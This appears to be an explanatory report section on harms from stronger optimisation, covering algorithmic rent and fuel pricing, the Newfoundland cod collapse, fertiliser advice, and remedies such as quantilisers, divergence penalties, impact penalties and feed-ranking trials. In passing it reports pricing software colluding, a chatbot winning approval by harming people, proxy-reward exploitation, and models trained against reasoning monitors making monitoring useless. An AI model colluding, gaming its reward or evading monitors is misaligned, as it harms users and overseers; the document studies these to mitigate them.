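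Authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they think it is very hard for people to achieve. The law therefore relied on a human limitation, much as privacy once relied on the cost of following suspects. If software overcomes that limitation, the protection disappears even though the rules are the same and everyone obeys them. A well-meaning shopkeeper may not notice that their software is colluding. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

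Investigators can at least test software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a company's pricing program and run it in a simulated market. With language models, they would also need the exact instructions and set-up, since small changes in either can affect prices.

The largest American case concerns a different arrangement, in which RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, and later added several large landlords. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the plaintiffs alleged that the software pooled competing landlords' private data, such as the rents tenants had agreed to pay, and so aligned the landlords' prices. In July 2026 Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, became the fifth defendant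 to settle.

RealPage itself had settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that the deal bars software that uses competitors' sensitive data that are less than a year old or concern active leases. A judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a private case, a court has approved nearly $360 million in payments to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Neither RealPage nor Willow Bridge admitted wrongdoing in settling with the department. The District of Columbia is still suing, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

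The Justice Department maintains that landlords can break the law by using shared pricing software even if they never contact each other, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far liability for using such software extends.

The RealPage cases show that competition law can adapt, but they are poor evidence about optimisation. It would be just as concerning if landlords gave their private figures to a common adviser who worked with pencil and paper. A ban on pooling private data wouldn't affect the German petrol stations, because their competitors' prices are public.

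### How Newfoundland lost its cod

People fished for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for more than four centuries before the stock collapsed. Until the 1950s, annual landings of the main stock, northern cod, stayed below about 300,000 tonnes. Then factory trawlers arrived from Europe. They could find shoals with sonar, fish far offshore in winter and freeze the catch on board. Landings peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to about 140,000 by 1978.

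In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast, which kept most foreign boats out, and then expanded its own offshore fleet. Landings were back up to about 270,000 tonnes in 1988. But by mid-1992 the spawning stock had fallen to perhaps a few tens of thousands of tonnes, from roughly 1.6 million in the early 1960s. The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, and some 30,000 people lost their work. The moratorium was supposed to last two years, but the government didn't formally end it until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

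A simple model shows how a bigger catch can lead to a different kind of outcome. Suppose the sea can support 3 million tonnes of cod, and the stock grows fastest at half that size, when it adds 300,000 tonnes a year. Starting from a full stock, a fleet can take 250,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. If it takes 350,000 tonnes a year, which is always more than the stock can replace, it can keep up that catch for about thirty years before the fish run out.

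Regulators might have stopped in time if they had seen the decline. One of their main guides was the catch rate, the amount of fish a boat catches for a given effort. But the catch rate can fall more slowly than the number of fish, because cod gather in shoals and trawlers search for them. Suppose a trawler needs one hour to find a shoal and nine hours to haul in its load when there are 1,000 shoals. When only 100 are left, the search takes ten hours, so each load takes 19 hours instead of 10. The catch rate has fallen by about half, although nine-tenths of the fish are gone. If better sonar has meanwhile made searching ten times faster, the catch rate hasn't fallen at all.

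Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries*, found that trawlers' catch rates rose as the northern cod declined, because the remaining fish crowded together and the boats followed them. Government scientists relied partly on these rates and overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s. Inshore crews, who set traps in fixed places, had complained of poor catches for years. Their less powerful method was the better guide to the stock because it caught only fish that came to the traps.

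The cod collapse meets all four tests for a harm that is new in kind. Trying harder to increase the catch eventually destroyed it. The trawlers used a strategy that small boats couldn't, and they caught offshore fish that had been safe only because nobody could reach them in winter. The trawlers also made the regulators' gauge unreliable.

The collapse also had other causes. Much of the extra fishing came from more boats rather than better ones, and governments encouraged the expansion. Hutchings and Myers (1994), in *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?*, blame overfishing, while other scientists give a larger role to unusually cold water around 1990. The cold may have sped up the collapse, but it came too late to explain the losses of the 1960s and 1970s.

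### When better optimisation reduces the damage

In farming, stronger optimisation can reduce harm. Crops need nitrogen, but whatever they don't absorb can wash into rivers or escape into the air. Suppose one half of a field needs 100 kilograms of fertiliser and the other half needs 200. A farmer who can't tell them apart may spread 200 on both. With a soil test, the farmer can use 100 kilograms less without losing any grain, which leaves that much less to pollute the river.

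*Pursuing sustainable productivity with millions of smallholder farmers* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Chinese campaign that did something similar with about 21 million farmers. Between 2005 and 2015, they received advice fitted to their local soil, crops and climate. Yields of maize, rice and wheat rose by about 11 per cent, while nitrogen use fell by 15 to 18 per cent. Estimated nitrogen losses fell from a little over 6 kilograms per tonne of grain to about 4.6. Even with the larger harvest, losses per hectare fell by nearly a fifth.

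The campaign's scientists wanted to reduce pollution as well as raise yields, so the campaign isn't a pure test of farmers pursuing profit harder. But farmers had a financial reason to follow the advice, because they harvested more and spent less on fertiliser. Google also had a financial reason to save energy in 2016, when it used machine learning to control cooling in its data centres and reported cutting the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent.

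*Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2014) found that farmers in Kansas pumped more groundwater after switching to sprinklers that waste less water, partly because they changed to crops that need more water. Using more water had become worthwhile because each litre produced more.

### Who pays for the side effect

These cases differ most clearly in who bears the loss. Wasted fertiliser costs the farmer money, so a farmer who gets better at making a profit will waste less of it. A fishing crew that takes a thousandth of the total catch gives up a whole tonne of cod today if it leaves that tonne in the sea, but it can expect only about a thousandth of whatever the tonne adds to future catches. When a petrol station raises its prices, the extra money that drivers pay becomes the station's profit.

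This protection is limited by how much the waste costs the farmer. If another kilogram of fertiliser costs 1 and saves grain worth 2 on average, a farmer will spread it even if most of it ends up in the river. Better information could also reveal patches of land where using more fertiliser would be profitable. In Kansas, wasted water cost farmers money, but most of the cost of the falling water table fell on other people, and the farmers' savings made it profitable to pump more.

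The effect of a stronger method also depends on whether the weakness of the old one had been protecting anything. Distance and winter ice had protected the offshore cod, and rival stations' slow reactions had protected drivers by making price cuts worthwhile. Petrol stations with no competitors nearby used the same kind of software, also to increase profit, but it had no competition to weaken and their margins did not rise. In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that these stations' highest prices fell.

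Finally, somebody has to be able to detect the damage. A soil test measures the nitrogen in the ground however the farmer raises the yield. But the trawlers' catch rates depended on how well the trawlers searched, so every improvement in the fleet made the fish stock look healthier than it was.

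## Whether weaker optimisation or a wider goal removes the harm

Newfoundland's cod might have survived if the optimiser had been weaker or its goal wider. The trawlers could have been less powerful with the same goal, or they could have stayed as powerful while somebody paid the crews for the fish they left in the sea.

Remedies like these also help identify the cause of a harm. If the harm disappears when people limit the optimiser but keep its objective, optimisation power was part of the cause. If it disappears when they widen the objective but leave the optimiser as strong as before, that suggests the narrow objective was part of the cause. Both can contribute to the same harm. Success with a wider objective is harder to interpret, because the new term may reduce the harm even if its absence did not cause it.

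### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit called a *quantiliser* in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take in the same position, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how well they meet the objective and picks at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the best.

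Suppose the staff of a news website are equally likely to write any of 1,000 headlines for a story. The least popular would get one click, the next would get two, and so on up to 1,000. The most popular headline is libellous and would cost the site $1 million.

| Method | Average clicks (approximate) | Chance of libel | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any headline at random | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
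| Pick at random from the top 10% | 950 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | 995 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Take the best | 1,000 | Certain | $1,000,000 |

Picking from the top tenth brings 90 per cent of the extra clicks that picking the best does, with a hundredth of the risk. Every row has the same objective, so the extra risk comes from pursuing clicks harder.

This method makes any headline at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base level, even for kinds of harm nobody has thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor proved this in general, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the objective. Ordinary testing has a similar cap, since keeping the best of fifty random headlines makes any headline at most fifty times as likely. For a feed that picks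 the best of 5,000 posts, the cap is 5,000 times, which gives little protection.

The guarantee protects only if harm is rare in the base distribution. If one in ten of the staff's headlines were libellous, a guarantee that the risk rises at most tenfold would give no protection. The risk also accumulates. After a hundred stories, the site that picks from the top tenth has a 63 per cent chance of having printed at least one libel, compared with about 10 per cent for the site that picks at random. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If ten successive choices form a single plan, a quantiliser could make that plan up to ten billion times as likely.

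A quantiliser may also lose more clicks than it does in this example. If one harmless headline would get a hundred times as many clicks as any other, picking from the top tenth would usually miss it.

### Stopping early

A simpler limit is to stop training before further optimisation becomes harmful. Marklund and colleagues point out that stopping early restricts how much an agent learns about its environment, which limits the good it can do as well as the harm. Karwowski and colleagues' cautious stopping rule had this drawback.

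Developers would lose less if they knew where the benefit peaks. Goldilocks' law doesn't identify the best amount of optimisation pressure, so someone has to keep measuring progress towards the intended goal, which can be expensive. If 60 per cent of people approve of one version of a chatbot and 57 per cent approve of the next, a developer would need about 4,200 people to rate each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Approval is also the wrong thing to measure if the chatbot has learned to win it by harming people, as happened in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

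### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers can also let training continue but subtract points as the system departs from a *base policy*, an existing behaviour they consider acceptable. Language-model developers commonly do this with a KL penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong thing in two ways.

One fault is that it compares actions one moment at a time. A driver who always steers one degree further left than usual barely changes each action, but still ends up in a ditch. The researchers therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

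The other fault of KL divergence is that it barely rises when rare, strange behaviour becomes much more common. Suppose a model originally gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a million times, and training makes that once in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, while an alternative measure, *χ² divergence* (chi-squared), is about 1. If the answer becomes ten times as common again, KL rises to about 0.08 and χ² to about 100. Penalising χ² divergence therefore helps with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, which a KL penalty hardly restrains.

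Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what the penalised system achieves. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r is 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 at a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. If further training raises the proxy gain only to 1 while χ² grows to 4, the guaranteed true gain falls to 0.14. If r is only 0.5, even a proxy gain of 0.8 at a χ² of 1 does not guarantee any true gain.

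They tested the penalties on versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations, and on a language model that answers questions. In the diabetes task, the true goal is the patient's health, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
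|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

(A language model that answers a single question has only one situation to deal with, so the two penalties in the bottom row differ only in using KL or χ².)

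The system did worse than the base policy in all four tasks without a penalty, and better in all four with the χ² penalty. The proxy was the same in both cases, so unrestrained optimisation was part of the cause.

However, in the pandemic task the χ² penalty allowed only 11 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, compared with about 85 per cent in the traffic and diabetes tasks. The penalty is also harder to implement, because the developer has to train an extra network to estimate how far behaviour has moved.

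The results probably also overstate somewhat how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real developer often can't measure true reward. They do give a formula for choosing a strength based on r, which only requires measuring the true goal during ordinary behaviour. They also didn't train the language model on its "true" reward because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that as well.

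### Penalties for side effects

Staying close to a base policy rules out good new strategies along with bad ones. An *impact penalty* is meant to be more selective. It subtracts points for changes to the world that the task doesn't require, which widens the goal without anyone having to list everything people value.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a version called *relative reachability*. It compares the situations an agent can still reach with those it could have reached if it had done nothing, and subtracts points for any that have become harder to reach. A robot that breaks a vase loses points because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. Under this penalty, a fishing fleet would lose few points for halving the stock of cod, because the stock would recover, but many for catching the last shoals.

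This penalty largely misses reversible harm. A website manager who moves an hour from fact-checking to writing headlines can move it back tomorrow, even though today's readers are worse off. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, might penalise this move. It gives the agent a set of other goals and subtracts points for any change in how well the agent could achieve them. If one of those goals is to print accurate stories, the manager would lose points for moving the hour. The method also penalises improvements, because an agent that suddenly becomes much better at achieving everything may have gained more power than its task needs.

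Both penalties leave the designer with difficult choices about what "doing nothing" means for a system that already runs an electricity grid, and how to weigh the penalty against the task. Laidlaw and colleagues say that hard constraints similarly only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. The penalties also depend on accurate measurement, which the regulators of the cod fishery didn't have.

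### Feeds that rank by what people say they want

The obvious way to widen a feed's goal is to ask its users what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared how young adults arranged a news feed for themselves with the order that would maximise engagement. Their arrangements matched the engagement order less well than random orders did. By this measure, shuffling the posts would have suited these users better than ranking them by engagement, which is evidence that the proxy worked against the intended goal.

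Their own feeds contained about as much from the other political side as the engagement feed did. This result is more encouraging than that of Milli and colleagues, whose reordering of Twitter feeds left people with fewer posts from the other side. What people say they want may depend a good deal on how and where researchers ask.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) supports this. When the researchers built feeds from interviews about what people wanted, 48 per cent of participants preferred the new feed and 29 per cent preferred the baseline. When people set out their wishes through a structured manual process, 33 per cent preferred the new feed, 28 per cent preferred the baseline, and the rest were indifferent. Participants were only choosing between feeds, so these results don't show whether they would still be happier with the new one after a month.

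Companies could add such a goal to a feed they already run. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) takes posts from Twitter's engagement feed and reorders them by the values they express. This is practical, but the feed still selects posts for engagement before they are reordered, so a post that people would value highly but rarely click on may never be included.

### A six-month trial of five rankings

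The largest field test of wider goals is the trial by Stray and colleagues, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension altered the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
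| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. People felt warmer towards their opponents but cooler towards their own side. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

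The effect on polarisation is small and somewhat uncertain. The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes, and with that many tests, a result that chance would produce one time in twenty is weaker evidence. But the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and the overall change was close to what Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down the feed.

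The new rankings also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that these rankings may have displaced posts people valued. So users don't necessarily enjoy a feed more when it reduces hostility.

Diverse Approval is the most direct test of ranking posts by approval across opposing groups, and its results are disappointing. A language model picked political posts that it predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The effect on polarisation could easily be due to chance, and time spent on X fell. The idea might work better if real people from both parties rated the posts.

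Together, this trial and the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues may suggest, but don't establish, that the choice of objective matters more for hostility than the strength of the optimisation. Switching off the ranking in the 2020 experiment had no significant effect on polarisation, but the experiment could have missed an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations, and it changed more than the strength of the optimisation. Add News reduced hostility, but that doesn't show that the ranking caused the hostility.

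### The added goal is another proxy

Software can't measure compassion or nuance directly, so it has to estimate them. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped this after finding that their classifier mostly responded to comment length. They also removed penalties for profanity and flirtation because the software too often flagged constructive posts.

They caught these faults in a trial where writers had no reason to adapt. If a whole platform had rewarded "nuance" with that classifier, writers would soon have learned to post longer comments. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to produce more constructive posts, but it would also produce posts that score well without being constructive. Similarly, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training AI models directly against the software that monitors their written reasoning, because this could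 make the monitoring useless.

A second imperfect measure can still help. Suppose the click counter overrates one headline in a thousand, a quality score also overrates one in a thousand, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Then both measures overrate only one headline in a million. A search of a thousand headlines has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a headline, but a search of a million has a 63 per cent chance. The second measure makes a good deal more optimisation safe, but a strong enough search will still find the exceptions. If both measures tend to overrate the same headlines, the search will find them much sooner.

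### The company that optimises less

Competition may undo even a remedy that works. If one company optimises its feed less strongly, its users may move to a rival that hasn't and be harmed there instead. The 2020 experiment gives this objection some support, since people spent less time on feeds without ranking.

A wider goal seems to reduce use less. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that we can't assume every platform is already at the point where any benefit to society must hurt the business.

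X's ranking may not have been very good at holding attention, and in the long run a better optimiser would probably leave no such free improvements. But if engagement has a smooth peak, a small step away from it reduces engagement very little, because the loss grows with the square of the distance. Suppose moving a tenth of the way towards a gentler feed removes a tenth of the harm. That step would lose only a hundredth as much engagement as the whole change, and moving halfway would lose a quarter as much. Competition is therefore a much stronger objection to large changes than to small ones, though this argument fails if a small change in the objective makes the system switch to a completely different strategy.

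One reply is to change what companies compete for. Wiblin and Harris discuss replacing adverts with a yearly subscription, which would reward a company for satisfying its users even if they spent five minutes a day on the site instead of fifty. Harris suggested that the US Congress could require the largest platforms to switch. Some people couldn't afford a subscription, so he proposed subsidising a basic version for everyone, and compared this to the rule that kept electricity on for people who fell behind on their bills during the pandemic.

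Subscriptions don't remove the measurement problem. A company still has to predict who will cancel, and it may well use time spent as a proxy for satisfaction. Subscriptions also don't protect people who never use the service but live with its effects on politics.

Another reply is to let users choose a weaker feed. Wiblin blocks his news feeds with browser extensions and visits particular people's pages instead. Harris compared relying on such measures to building a nuclear power plant in a town and telling residents to buy their own protective suits. Making the weaker feed the default would reach people who never change their settings. Under Meta's settlement, young users have to select the unpersonalised feed themselves. But a company that changes its default by itself still risks losing users to one that doesn't.

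Rules that apply to all competitors deal with that risk directly, just as a fishing quota keeps a crew that limits its catch from losing out to crews that otherwise wouldn't. Meta's settlement works somewhat like this, because its time limits become stricter if rivals accept similar ones. But a rule has to be enforceable. An inspector can check a two-hour limit or a ban on using a signal such as viewing time much more easily than an instruction to optimise less, because there is no agreed scale for measuring optimisation.

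Publishing the ranking formula would make it easier to inspect, but Harris pointed out that it would also help people game the system. Wiblin and Harris add that politicians may mismanage services they don't understand, or use control over them to promote their own views. A mistake in a rule that applies to every company would affect them all, which is a reason to test new rankings on some users or regions before requiring them everywhere.
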